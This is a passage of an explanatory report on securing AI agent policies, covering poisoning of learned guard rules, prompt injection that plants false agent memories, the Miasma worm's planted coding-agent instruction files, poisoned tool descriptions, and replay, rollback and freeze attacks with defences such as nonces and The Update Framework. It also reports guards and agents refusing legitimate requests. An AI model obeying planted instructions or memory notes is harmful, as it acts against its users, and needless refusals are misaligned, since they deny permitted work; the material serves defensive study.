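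The size of the loss is uncertain. The agent completed 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first batch and 52% in a second batch of ten runs. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (24% to 50% and 38% to 65%), and Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in the commercial service that ran the models. Every poisoned run in both batches did worse than the clean version. More poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule further, so the attacker needs to succeed only once. Later harmless use weakened the effect, and the agent's success rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule.

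They tested two mitigations against the second batch. Showing the model that writes the rules a similar but legitimate request next to the attack raised success from 52% to 82%. A broadness check raised it to 88%. Before SED stores a rule, a model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the check tests whether the rule would block them. The check also looks for a condition about where the request came from. A rule that is too broad goes back for rewriting, at most twice, and the new version must still catch the original attack. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 needed no change, the check narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad.

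The difference between 82% and 88% is too small to show that the broadness check is better, and the order reversed when the agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Success rose from 44% to 72% with the legitimate example and to 60% with the broadness check. These figures are rough, since Noor and Jiang describe ten runs scored on two tasks, which would give 20 results, and 44% of 20 is not a whole number. Noor and Jiang suggest that a precisely worded rule may still depend on the agent applying it properly, and they saw agents refuse legitimate requests even when the rule contained the right exception. The broadness check has the practical advantage that nobody has to choose the legitimate examples by hand.

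The attack fails if the agent ignores the hidden instruction, because SED then has no harmful episode to learn from. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored it in all 16 trials, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ignored it in 16 trials of a banking version. Nemotron followed it in 15 of 16 trials and gpt-oss-120b in 13.

An attacker could get around this by making SED's judge find harm where there was none. Noor and Jiang tested this attack by putting forged receipts and audit logs in the data that tools returned. The judge was right in all ten cases because it checked what the agent had actually done. But ten cases are too few to rule out a trick that works one time in five, which would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

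Four other direct attacks also failed. Noor and Jiang tried to get a hidden instruction into the text of a learned rule, to bury a useful rule under many others, to make SED merge related rules into an unsafe one, and to split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps. SED seems much easier to make too strict than too lax, at least partly because it learns only from harmful episodes and writes defensive rules about them. An attacker can use this normal learning to add restrictions but has no obvious way to use it to add permissions.

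Rules can also be poisoned without an attacker. SED's judge occasionally classed legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. SED can then learn a restrictive rule from the mistake. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning but did not measure how often it happens. In the refund system, a judge that mistook one unusually generous refund for fraud could cause many similar refunds to fail.

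### Why poisoned guards tend to refuse more

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in a guard whose memory entries each describe both when to block a type of request and when to allow a similar but harmless one. Noor and Jiang borrowed this idea for their first mitigation. Choi and colleagues first tested an attacker who could influence only the feedback from which the guard learns. At a poisoning rate of 20%, mislabelling harmful requests as safe raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 2.5%, and mislabelling safe requests as harmful raised the false refusal rate from 10.8% to 15.4%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, false refusals did not rise.

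A second attacker could write entries directly into the memory. False refusals then reached 32.1%, but attack success still never exceeded 2.5%. Choi and colleagues explain that the guard uses retrieved entries as background for its own decision, so a false permission does not override it. This explains the low attack success better than the rise in false refusals, because the guard also used false prohibitions only as background. Perhaps a false prohibition is enough to cause a refusal when the guard already rates a request as suspicious.

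Choi and colleagues also tested a remedy, giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval. The injected entries stopped reaching the guard, and false refusals returned to 10.8%. Honest entries that nobody had vetted would presumably stop reaching the guard too, so it would learn from new attacks only as fast as someone could vet the entries. They did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's instructions and writes false permissions to exploit them.

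Restrictive poisoning can do harm even though no money leaves the company. A competitor could use it to block honest customers' refunds, and staff who tire of false refusals may switch the defence off.

### False memories

An agent's ordinary memory is easier to poison permissively, because it stores facts and preferences that the agent later acts on. Much of the earlier research assumed the attacker had direct access to the memory or to the user's account, an assumption that *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises as impractical. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead limited the attacker to placing content in material the agent would read, such as a document or an email.

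They describe four ways such content becomes a memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something. It may save a statement because it has standing instructions to keep useful information. It may keep the statement when it summarizes a long conversation, or build it into a reusable procedure after finishing a task. In one of their examples, a web page leads the agent to record that its user prefers to skip two-factor verification, and the agent skips it in later sessions.

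Across 3,240 test cases, the attacker's content entered the memory of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, 34% of the time and the memory of HERMES, another agent, 67% of the time. Once there, it influenced a later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. The overall success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

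Both agents ran on the same model, so differences in their design probably explain most of the gap. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it decides to search. The test used only one model and supplied some of the content as labelled text instead of through real tools, so the rates may differ in practice.

Screening for prompt injection helps only partly. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The best one caught 84% of attacks with obvious warning signs, such as an explicit request to remember something, but only 43% of attacks that read like ordinary facts. Adapting that detector to memory attacks did not help. A false statement about company procedure contains no suspicious command, so the system would have to check whether the source has any authority to state procedure.

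Companies already try to plant notes in the memory of other people's AI assistants. In a February report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, Microsoft (2026) described 50 distinct attempts, found over 60 days in links sent by email, by 31 ordinary businesses looking for publicity. Many of the links sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI, but clicking one also asked the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and whether they worked varied between assistants and over time. If the refund company's agent kept such a note about a repair shop, it might give too much weight to that shop's damage reports for months afterwards.

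### Instruction files and tool descriptions

Coding agents read standing instructions and settings from files stored alongside the code they work on. Anyone who can change those files can change what the agents do for every developer who opens the project.

In June 2026 a self-spreading program called Miasma added such files to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*. Opening an affected project in a coding agent would run a program that stole passwords and access keys. SafeDep found the planted settings in 123 projects and considers that a minimum. In one case, the same change reached five projects within 49 seconds. One planted file was a plain-language rule for a model to follow, which is policy poisoning in the strict sense. Others used settings that start programs automatically, regardless of the model's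 output.

GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's projects because of the worm, as The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) reported. Microsoft later said it had reviewed and restored the affected projects, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

Attackers can also poison the rules through tool descriptions. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and when the agent should use it, and whoever maintains the tool can change that description without touching the company's policy. Tiffany and colleagues' system keeps hostile emails and web pages out of the policies it writes, but it relies on the tools' documentation, so a false description would go straight into those policies.

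### What a signature stops

The refund company's administrator can sign the policy with a private key, and the decision point can verify the signature before it loads any rules. If someone without the key then edits the policy in the database, verification fails. The signature has to cover the complete set of rules, because if the administrator signs each rule separately, an attacker can delete a prohibition and leave every remaining signature valid. Even a signature over the whole set does not show that the set is current.

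| Route | Does a signature stop it? |
|---|---|
| Direct write to the policy store | Yes, if it covers the whole rule set and the attacker lacks the key |
| False rule brought in by retrieval | Yes, if the search returns only signed rules and the attacker cannot get one signed |
| Bad rule the system learns by itself | No, because the system is authorised to write its own rules and would sign this one too |
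| False entry in an agent's memory | No, if the agent itself saves the entry |
| Altered instruction file | Yes for an outsider's edit, no if the attacker controls the signing process |
| False tool description | Only if someone other than the publisher changed it |
| Bad policy from an authorised insider | No |

In the Miasma campaign, the source code changes that SafeDep examined were unsigned, so a rule against unsigned changes would probably have stopped them. But an earlier wave of the campaign hit more than 90 versions of Red Hat software packages with malicious code that was signed. Expert Insights reported that the attackers abused a legitimate publishing process and that the signatures were authentic. Scanners that trusted signed packages let the code through.

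Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured what an attacker gains from a signing key. In their system, one agent reviews proposed actions and another carries them out. They replaced the reviewer with a compromised one that forged approvals, then gave it 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. All 24 unsafe actions went ahead when there were no further checks, and also when the system required a signed approval but the attacker held the key. Separately checking each action against a written policy stopped all 24. They concluded that a signature shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted, though they ran this comparison only once.

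The separate check worked because the attacker could not change the policy behind it, but an insider entitled to sign policies can. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual design with no measurements, assigns deciding, issuing authorisations and enforcing them to different layers. Goujon argues that only the deciding layer can widen the system's permissions on its own. This separation therefore does not stop an insider who writes the deciding layer's rules from widening those permissions.

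A dishonest administrator at the refund company would probably avoid anything as visible as a $2,000 limit for everyone. An exemption for "priority business customers" would look like an ordinary commercial decision, and a friend's company could be the only one that qualifies. The signature identifies the administrator afterwards, and a fingerprint of the rules stored with each decision, as in Joshi and colleagues' prototype, shows which refunds the exemption affected. The company could catch the change before it takes effect by requiring a second person's approval or by testing each new policy on cases with known answers. To catch a permissive change, those cases must include requests that should not succeed, unlike the ones in Noor and Jiang's broadness check. An example is a $340 refund that has to go to a manager whoever the customer is. The administrator must not be able to edit the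 tests, and they will miss this exemption unless someone has thought to include a priority business customer.

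## Why does a valid signature not stop a replayed message?

After the manager approves the $340 refund, the decision point sends the payment gateway a signed verdict to release $340 to the card ending in 4417. The gateway verifies the signature using the verdict's text, the signature and the decision point's public key. All three will be the same next month, so the check will again show that the verdict is authentic and unaltered. If someone keeps a copy of the verdict and sends it again, the gateway pays a second time. The rule layer's search for earlier refunds does not prevent this, because it ran before the decision point issued the verdict.

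The verdict also leaves out the order number, so its text alone does not let the gateway distinguish a copy from a new refund for another $340 machine bought with the same card.

Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (1994) describes the same weakness in a signed bank transfer. An attacker who works out which captured message is the transfer can send it again without forging anything. Syverson also counts it as a replay when the attacker blocks the original message and delivers it later. The gateway would then pay only once, but perhaps after the company had cancelled the refund.

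Encrypting the connection hides the verdict from eavesdroppers, but an attacker can resend a message without being able to read it. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, normally detects a copy inserted into the same connection, but it doesn't protect the verdict outside that connection. The gateway may log the decrypted verdict, and anyone who can read the log may be able to resend the verdict over a new encrypted connection. The IETF, which writes internet standards, warns in *RFC 9449* (2023) that attackers can harvest authorisation codes from logged web messages.

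### The Needham-Schroeder exchange

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) assumed an attacker who could alter, copy and replay any message on the network, but one of its protocols still turned out to be vulnerable to a replay attack. The protocol gives two parties, Alice and Bob, a new secret key for one conversation. They share no secret beforehand, but each shares a long-term key with a central server.

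1. Alice sends the server her name, Bob's name and a nonce, a value she has not used before.
2. The server replies with her nonce, Bob's name, a new conversation key and a sealed packet, all encrypted with Alice's long-term key. The packet contains the conversation key and Alice's name, encrypted with Bob's long-term key.
3. Alice forwards the packet to Bob, who decrypts it.
4. Bob sends Alice a nonce of his own, encrypted with the conversation key.
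5. Alice subtracts one from it and returns the result, encrypted with the same key.

Alice would reject an old reply from the server because it would contain the wrong nonce, but Bob's packet contains nothing that shows its age. Needham and Schroeder noted that Bob would have to remember Alice's old keys indefinitely to be sure that the key in the packet was new, and they added the last two messages so that he wouldn't have to.

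Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, considered what happens when an old conversation key leaks. Suppose an attacker records message 3 in March and has stolen or broken that conversation's key by June. The attacker sends Bob the old packet. Bob decrypts it, finds Alice's name and a key, and sends a nonce encrypted with that key. The attacker decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and replies. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, who may be offline. The packet never expires, so the attacker can repeat this indefinitely. Schroeder, Gifford and Needham made this point in *Authentication Revisited*, where they summarised the criticism and discussed a solution.

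Bob's nonce proved that someone who had the key had just answered, but not that the key was new. *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1994) states the general principle that using an old key recently does not make it any safer.

Denning and Sacco's remedy was to put a timestamp in the server's reply and in Bob's packet. Bob refuses a packet that is too old, which makes messages 4 and 5 unnecessary. But the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* page lists an attack that Gavin Lowe published in 1997. The attacker resends the packet to Bob while the timestamp is still valid, and Bob takes it for a request to start a second conversation, because the timestamp limits the packet's age but not how many times he can accept it.

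### Nonces and challenge-response

The gateway can block replays by sending the decision point a new random number with each request and accepting only a signed verdict that includes that number. A copy of last month's verdict contains an old number, so the gateway rejects it.

This adds a round trip, and the gateway has to remember the number until the answer arrives. However, the method does not need synchronised clocks, as the IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) points out. *RFC 9334* is a framework for remote attestation, in which one machine checks evidence about the state of another. The extra trip hardly matters for a refund that has just waited for a manager. But both sides must be available to exchange messages, so the method does not suit approvals sent by email.

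The number should also be hard to predict. Abadi and Needham give the example of a computer that asks a time server for the time and uses a nonce to recognise the answer. An attacker who can predict a future nonce sends it to the server early and keeps the genuine answer. When the computer later uses that nonce, the attacker delivers the old answer and the computer sets its clock back.

Alternatively, the decision point can choose the nonce and the gateway can keep a list of used nonces. This saves the round trip, but the list grows without limit unless old verdicts expire.

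With either method, the nonce shows that the message is new, but the facts in it may still be old. *RFC 9334* notes that machine evidence can contain values recorded long before the challenge. Similarly, the decision point could answer today's challenge with a verdict based on last week's order record, and a sensor could answer with an old reading.

### A 60-second window

Timestamps avoid the round trip and let the gateway delete old nonces. Suppose the gateway accepts a verdict for 60 seconds after its timestamp, and the decision point timestamps one at 12:00:00. If both clocks agree, the gateway handles copies of that verdict as follows.

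| Verdict arrives | Timestamp only | Timestamp and list of used nonces |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:01, the original | Pays | Pays and records the nonce |
| 12:00:40, a copy | Pays again | Refuses, because the nonce is on the list |
| 12:01:30, a copy | Refuses, because the verdict is too old | Refuses, because the verdict is too old |

If the gateway checks only the timestamp, it accepts every copy that arrives in the first minute, and an attacker could send hundreds. Also keeping a list of the nonces it has already seen lets it reject those copies and accept only the original. The gateway can delete the nonce once 12:01:00 has passed, because the timestamp check will then reject any copy. At 50 verdicts a second, the list would hold about 3,000 nonces.

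Clocks rarely agree exactly, so receivers often allow for some error. The software library Attesto accepts signed proofs up to 60 seconds old by default, and also those stamped up to 60 seconds in the future. If the gateway did the same, a verdict stamped 12:01:00 could arrive at 12:00:00 and remain valid until 12:02:00. A gateway that deleted nonces 60 seconds after arrival would then pay a copy that came at 12:01:30. The safe rule is

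longest storage time = maximum age + maximum lead

which here is 60 + 60 = 120 seconds, or about 6,000 nonces. In *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion among people working on an OpenID login standard, a participant likewise noted that the acceptance window dictates how long the server must remember each identifier.

Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed from the Needham-Schroeder protocol, works this way with a longer window. It tolerates clock differences of up to five minutes, and each server stores the timestamps it receives for five minutes to detect copies (Davis, Geer and Ts'o, *Kerberos With Clocks Adrift*, 1996).

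The list is small but hard to keep reliably. If the company runs several gateways, an attacker can send a copy to one that has not yet recorded the payment. *RFC 9449* describes this gap for authorisation codes that are supposed to work only once. If a restart wipes the list, the gateway would have to refuse all verdicts for two minutes to be safe.

Timestamps also make the system's security depend on its clocks. Abadi and Needham advise keeping differences between clocks much smaller than the window for accepting messages. If a sender's clock runs fast, an attacker can save a message stamped with a future time and use it when that time comes. Davis and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a computer restarts after a power failure with an unreliable clock. An attacker who replays all of the previous day's traffic could get the computer to accept an old, stolen key. They propose one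 challenge-response exchange when a machine joins the network, and timestamps after that.

### Counters

The decision point could instead number its verdicts, and the gateway could accept only a verdict numbered higher than the last one it accepted. This needs no clock and no extra round trip, and the gateway stores only one number per sender.

But the verdicts have to arrive in order. If verdict 1,042 arrives before verdict 1,041, the gateway refuses 1,041, and an honest customer goes unpaid until someone issues a new verdict. The gateway could accept late verdicts by keeping a short list of missing numbers, though this would use more memory. The gateway and the decision point must also save their counters through restarts. If the gateway's counter returns to zero, it will accept old verdicts again. The gateway will refuse new verdicts if the decision point's counter returns to zero.

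A counter also does not limit a message's age. An attacker who intercepts verdict 1,042 and blocks everything after it can deliver it a week later, and it will still have the highest number the gateway has received. The permissions in Suresh and Gao's *AGENTCAP* avoid this by having both a call limit and an expiry time.

### Binding a message to its recipient and purpose

A message can be new and still reach the wrong recipient. A public-key protocol in Denning and Sacco's 1981 paper had this flaw. Alice signs a conversation key and a timestamp, then encrypts the result for Bob. In 1994, Abadi and Needham showed that Bob can remove the encryption, encrypt the signed part for a third person, Carol, and impersonate Alice until the timestamp expires. Carol sees a genuine signature and a recent timestamp, but nothing in the signed part shows that Alice meant it for Bob. Abadi and Needham therefore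 recommend naming the parties in a message whenever its meaning depends on who they are.

The refund verdict should therefore identify the gateway, the session, the order and the action it permits. A copy would then fail if sent to another gateway or used for another order. But a copy sent to the same gateway for the same order would still contain all the right details. Syverson notes that naming the sender and receiver does not stop a message from reaching its intended recipient late, and that freshness checks alone do not stop an attacker from mixing messages from two concurrent exchanges. A system therefore usually needs both kinds of check.

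Binding protects only the details the signature covers. The signed proof in *RFC 9449* covers a web request's method and address but not its body, a deliberate choice to keep the standard simple. The IETF acknowledges that an attacker who can change the body may be able to replay the proof with different contents, though it considers TLS sufficient protection in many setups. If the refund system used such a proof and signed nothing else, the same proof would be valid for a $340 refund and a $3,400 one.

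The sender also has to know these details when it signs. If the main gateway fails and the company switches to a backup, all verdicts addressed to the main gateway become useless, and the decision point has to issue new ones.

### The nonce that Veraison did not check

A nonce protects the receiver only if the receiver checks that the nonce in the reply matches the one it sent. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that two checking modules in Veraison, an open-source program for remote attestation, lacked this comparison. A company might use such a program to confirm that its agent's server is running approved software before accepting the agent's requests.

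The evidence comes from a TPM, a security chip that records measurements of the software on a machine and signs them. For each session, Veraison sends the machine a new nonce, and the machine includes it in the signed evidence. The module Sokolov tested verified the signature and compared the measurements with approved values, but did not check the nonce in the evidence. Old evidence therefore received the verdict "affirming". An attacker could save evidence from a healthy machine, tamper with the machine and then present the saved evidence as current.

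The omission was easy to miss because Veraison copied the session's nonce into its signed result, so a reader could assume that the nonce came from the evidence. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem either, since new evidence passes with or without the comparison. A test would have to submit old evidence to reveal it.

Sokolov's fix added one line of code to extract the nonce from the evidence and a short rule to compare it with the session's nonce. After that, the evidence was still "affirming" in its own session, but the same bytes were "contraindicated" in a new one.

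Sokolov ran only one of the two faulty modules and found the same omission in the other by reading its code. Three modules for other kinds of hardware do make the comparison, so the designers evidently knew it was needed. The experiment used a simulated TPM, but this does not affect the result because the fault was in Veraison's checking code. Sokolov reported the fault on 28 June 2026. A maintainer approved a change, proposed on 10 July, that extracts the nonce and adds tests for replayed evidence. The change does not include Sokolov's comparison rule, so operators may still have to add one.

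Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* describes an agent toolkit that can check whether a signed reply is fresh. When the caller requests this check, the other side must include a new nonce in its signed reply, and the toolkit rejects any reply with the wrong nonce. The toolkit also ignores saved results from earlier checks, which would otherwise let it accept an old answer without a new exchange.

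### Sequence numbers for prompts

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies counters to AI agents. In this design, software signs each prompt and keeps a sequence number for the agent's context, meaning its conversation history and intermediate results. Each tool call raises the number by one. A signed request includes the current number, and the enforcement point rejects the request if that number doesn't match the context's. The request also carries a timestamp. The prompt's signature covers the context's identity, so a prompt from one session should fail in another.

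A correctly enforced counter does stop a second use, but the experimental evidence is thin. Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false positives, but for replay they describe only one scenario, in which an attacker reuses a prompt from an earlier session. They do not report how many attacks they ran, and they leave the full evaluation to appendices that they promise to release after the paper is accepted. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the implementation builds on the MACAW platform.

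Protection against replay in their system depends on the enforcement point's comparison, much as it did in Veraison. One of their tables instead cites the third of the four theorems they prove as the guarantee, but that theorem limits how many times one prompt can give rise to another and does not address freshness.

Requiring an exact match could also cause trouble for agents that make several tool calls at once. If two requests both carry the number 7, the first to finish raises the context's number to 8, and the enforcement point would reject the second unless it had already checked it. The agent would have to make its calls one at a time or sign the rejected request again.

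## What happens when an old policy is accepted as the current one?

Suppose the company's automatic refund limit was $2,000 until last month, when a run of fraud led the administrator to cut it to $200. Version 41 of the policy contains the old limit and version 42 the new one. The administrator signed both, and both signatures are still valid. An attacker who gets the decision point to load version 41 again has raised the limit tenfold without forging anything. Old versions are easy to find in backups and caches, so the attacker can look for the one that suits them best.

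In a rollback attack, someone supplies version 41 to a decision point that has already used version 42. In a freeze attack, someone withholds version 42, so the decision point keeps using version 41. Often the cause is an out-of-date cached copy of the policy rather than an attacker.

A decision point that stores the highest version number it has accepted can reject a rollback. As with numbered verdicts, this does not help against a freeze, so the decision point also needs a way to detect when version 41 has become too old to trust.

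A system can break a rule by using outdated information, even without an attack and even if the information is only a fraction of a second out of date. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two requests arrive for one credit each. Each request is within budget on its own, but both are checked against the total of 9, so both are allowed and spending reaches 11. If a person has to approve a request, hours can pass between the budget check and the spending, so the paper's design checks the budget again once the approval arrives.

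### Linux package managers in 2008

Software updates had this problem long before AI agents did. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) studied ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Many download from mirrors, where outside organisations host copies of the official software collection. The study assumed an attacker who controls a mirror and has old packages with known security holes, but no signing key.

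All ten package managers were vulnerable to freeze attacks. Three had the strongest protection in the study because they could check a signature on the file used to verify everything else in the collection. Yet they accepted an old signed copy of that file because they never compared its timestamp with the previous copy's. Stork, a research package manager, made this comparison and resisted replays, but it was still vulnerable to freezes. Most package managers would not replace an installed package with an older one, so a replay worked against them only when someone installed a package for the first time.

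Cappos and colleagues easily got control of a mirror by inventing a company and an administrator, renting a server for $200 a month and applying to five Linux distributions. All five accepted the server as an official mirror, and military and government computers were among those that connected to it. Ulen reported the replay weakness to Ubuntu, one of the five, in *Package managers vulnerable to replay and endless data attacks*, and Ubuntu later released fixes.

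Debian and Ubuntu already had a partial defence, a separate server for security updates. If that server was down, clients skipped it and relied on the mirrors. A refund system that falls back on a cached policy when it can't reach the policy store has the same weakness, because an attacker can keep an old policy in use just by blocking access to the store.

### The Update Framework's checks, in order

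Cappos and Samuel's findings led to The Update Framework, a specification for secure updates on which work began in 2009. It applies to any kind of file, so the company could use it to distribute refund policies. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role lists the keys that clients should trust for every role.
- The targets role lists the genuine files, with their sizes and hashes. Here that means the policy file.
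- The snapshot role lists the current version number of each targets list.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement, renewed often, that identifies the latest snapshot.

The decision point, as the client, keeps the files it accepted last time. An update then goes as follows.

1. It notes the time and uses that time for every expiry check in the update.
2. It updates its root file one version at a time. Each new file must have a number exactly one higher than the last, with enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. The final one must not have expired.
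3. It downloads the timestamp statement and checks the signature. It rejects a statement that has a lower number than the last one or points to an older snapshot, which would indicate a rollback. It also rejects an expired statement, which may indicate a freeze. If the number is unchanged, there is nothing new and the update stops.
4. It downloads the snapshot and compares it with the timestamp statement, then checks its signature and expiry date. No targets list may have a lower number than before, and none may have disappeared.
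5. It checks the targets list against the snapshot in the same way, including its signature and expiry date.
6. It downloads the policy file and accepts it only if the hash matches.

If the timestamp statement expires after 24 hours, a freeze can last about a day before the decision point detects it. However, step 3, read literally, lets a client that receives the same old statement again stop when it finds the number unchanged, before it checks the expiry. For software, an expired statement only has to prevent new installations. A decision point applies its policy to every refund, so it should also keep checking whether the policy it already has is still in date.

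A new decision point has no earlier version to compare with the policy it receives. Companies often start extra copies of a service when traffic rises, and a copy with an empty disk would accept version 41 until the accompanying statement expired. A short expiry time also limits how long this can happen.

Separating the roles limits the damage from a stolen key. The company can keep most of its signing keys offline, but the timestamp key has to be on a connected machine because an automated process renews the timestamp statement. A thief with only the timestamp key could keep certifying an old snapshot as the latest until the snapshot expired, but could not write a new rule.

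Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these frequent renewals, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of The Update Framework and the threat they address fairly narrow. They also add a way for the system to fail, because if the signing process breaks down over a long weekend, every decision point is left with an expired policy. If decision points refuse every request once their policy expires, an attacker who can block updates for a day can stop all refunds. The Update Framework cannot stop someone who controls the connection from blocking updates, and is designed only to make sure the client notices.

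Rollback checks are also easy to get wrong. According to Cybersecurity Help, the framework's own Go implementation mishandled them for every role except root, so a remote attacker could force clients to install older software.

### Old parts and old verdicts

The refund policy has several parts, including coded rules, the judge model's instructions and the model itself. Each part might be genuine even though nobody approved the combination. Suppose version 41 had a $2,000 limit and told the judge model to examine anything over $200 closely. Version 42 lowered the limit to $200 and relaxed the instructions, since managers would now see the larger refunds. An attacker who combined the old limit with the new instructions would get a system more permissive than either version. The Update Framework calls this a mix-and-match attack, and the snapshot exists partly to prevent it. Rolling back the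 judge model could also restore a backdoor that the company had removed.

Even after the decision point has loaded version 42, a verdict it issued under version 41 may still be waiting in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each authorisation carries the version numbers of whatever it was based on. The enforcement point compares them with the current numbers and rejects the authorisation if they differ. The agent may then request a new one, which goes through the complete process under the current rules. The numbers need to change only when earlier authorisations need reconsidering, so correcting a spelling mistake need not cancel every pending refund.

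*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) also requires the system to still carry out actions whose permission is current or has been renewed. Without this requirement, a gateway that rejected every action would count as perfectly protected against stale permissions.

### Going back on purpose

Suppose the company publishes version 43 to add a rule about coffee machines, and a mistake in it blocks every refund. The quickest fix is to return to version 42, but a decision point protected against rollback will reject any version below 43.

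Goujon's AAM/5C model deals with this by separating a policy's content from its number, which Goujon calls an epoch. The company publishes the content of version 42 again as epoch 44 and revokes the permissions issued under epoch 43. It never makes epoch 42 valid again, because that would also restore permissions from that epoch that the company had since revoked. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that change their own software. A restored version gets a new sequence number and does not get back any budget it has already spent.

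Epochs only work if enforcement points can check which ones are valid. Goujon requires each enforcement point to refuse actions when its information about revocations is older than a fixed limit. With a limit of one minute, a revoked permission could still be used for up to a minute, while a much shorter limit would stop refunds during brief network faults. Goujon calls the time a new minimum epoch takes to reach every enforcement point critical, but has not measured it.

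In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) built and tested REBOUND, a system for authorised rollback. Earlier systems sign a hash of all the stored data together with the value of a hardware counter that can only go up. They reject any data whose counter value is not current, so they block an administrator who restores an old version to repair a bad release, just as they block an attacker. In REBOUND, a trusted monitor checks a rollback request against a policy on who may restore what. It then restores all the affected files together or none of them, records the request in a log that reveals tampering, and seals the old content as a new state with a new counter value.

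Adding only a "restore" button to an earlier system would leave it open to attack. The administrator has to choose from a list of past versions, and an attacker who controls the storage can supply an old list with its genuine signature. That list might include a version the company has since banned as unsafe. Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback attack. REBOUND prevents it by including the version history, and which versions are still eligible, in the latest sealed state.

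In tests on GitLab, a service for building and releasing software, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the time of complex ones. The tests did not cover AI policies, but a policy is a small set of files that changes far less often than the data systems like REBOUND usually protect.

With either design, the security of a rollback depends on who may order one, since an insider with that authority could restore the $2,000 limit through the proper channel. When the company lowers a limit because of fraud, it should therefore also mark the old version as ineligible for rollback. Restoring a looser policy should require the same approvals as any other loosening. These precautions slow emergency repairs, as do signing keys kept offline. Research offers little guidance on this trade-off for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory,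 found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Agents that act after a policy change

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the rules change while a group of two, four or eight AI agents is working. In half the cases the change allowed a forbidden action, and in the other half it forbade an allowed one. The researchers compared agents that used a cached copy of the old policy, agents that reread the current policy before proposing an action, and agents that reread it and then had to pass a version gate. The gate checked that each proposal was tied to the current policy version and had a correct record of the messages it came from.

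| Policy handling | Forbidden actions carried out (240 cases) | Allowed actions carried out (120 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread | 1 | 120 |
| Reread and version gate | 0 | 83 |

As expected from the design, agents that followed the cached policy were always wrong, because the policy reversed in every case. The comparison between rereading alone and the gated system is more informative. The gate eliminated one forbidden action, a difference that could easily be chance, and blocked 37 of the 120 allowed ones. Zhang and colleagues had set targets in advance of at most 2% wrong actions and at least 90% of allowed actions completed. Rereading alone met both targets, but the gated system completed only 69% of allowed actions.

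Outdated rules probably did not cause most of these refusals. Every proposal was valid under the policy version its agent had read, but only 170 of 240 passed the gate's combined check of the action and its record. In a separate experiment, ordinary software kept such records instead of the models, and the records were complete in all 480 cases. A gate that used software-kept records might block far fewer allowed actions, but the policy-change experiment did not test this.

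Telling an agent that its proposal was out of date did not help either. In a second test, with new cases, the gate rejected proposals based on the old policy, and the agents got a message describing the mismatch and one chance to fix it. None of the corrected proposals passed, so none of the 120 allowed actions went ahead. Agents that started from the current policy completed all 120 and carried out no forbidden actions. For the refund agent, this suggests discarding a rejected proposal and starting again from the current rules.

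Rereading did so well partly because nobody could tamper with the policy in the experiment. It works well against a stale cache, but in a rollback attack the agent would reread version 41 and follow it. A version gate could still catch the mistake if it got the current version number from a source the attacker did not control.

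## How are approvals and payments replayed against AI agents?

An agent's record of its own actions can go out of date, just as a policy can. Many agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent, save checkpoints of the agent's state and return to the latest one after a crash. If the refund agent crashes just after sending a refund and restarts from a checkpoint saved before it, the restored state has no record of the refund, even though the money has left the company.

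Ordinary software can repeat payments in the same way, so payment providers use idempotency keys. The sender attaches an identifier to each request, and the server stores it with the result. If a request with the same key arrives later, the server returns the stored result without paying again. Unlike a nonce, which only lets the receiver refuse a copy, an idempotency key also lets an honest sender retry safely when the first reply was lost.

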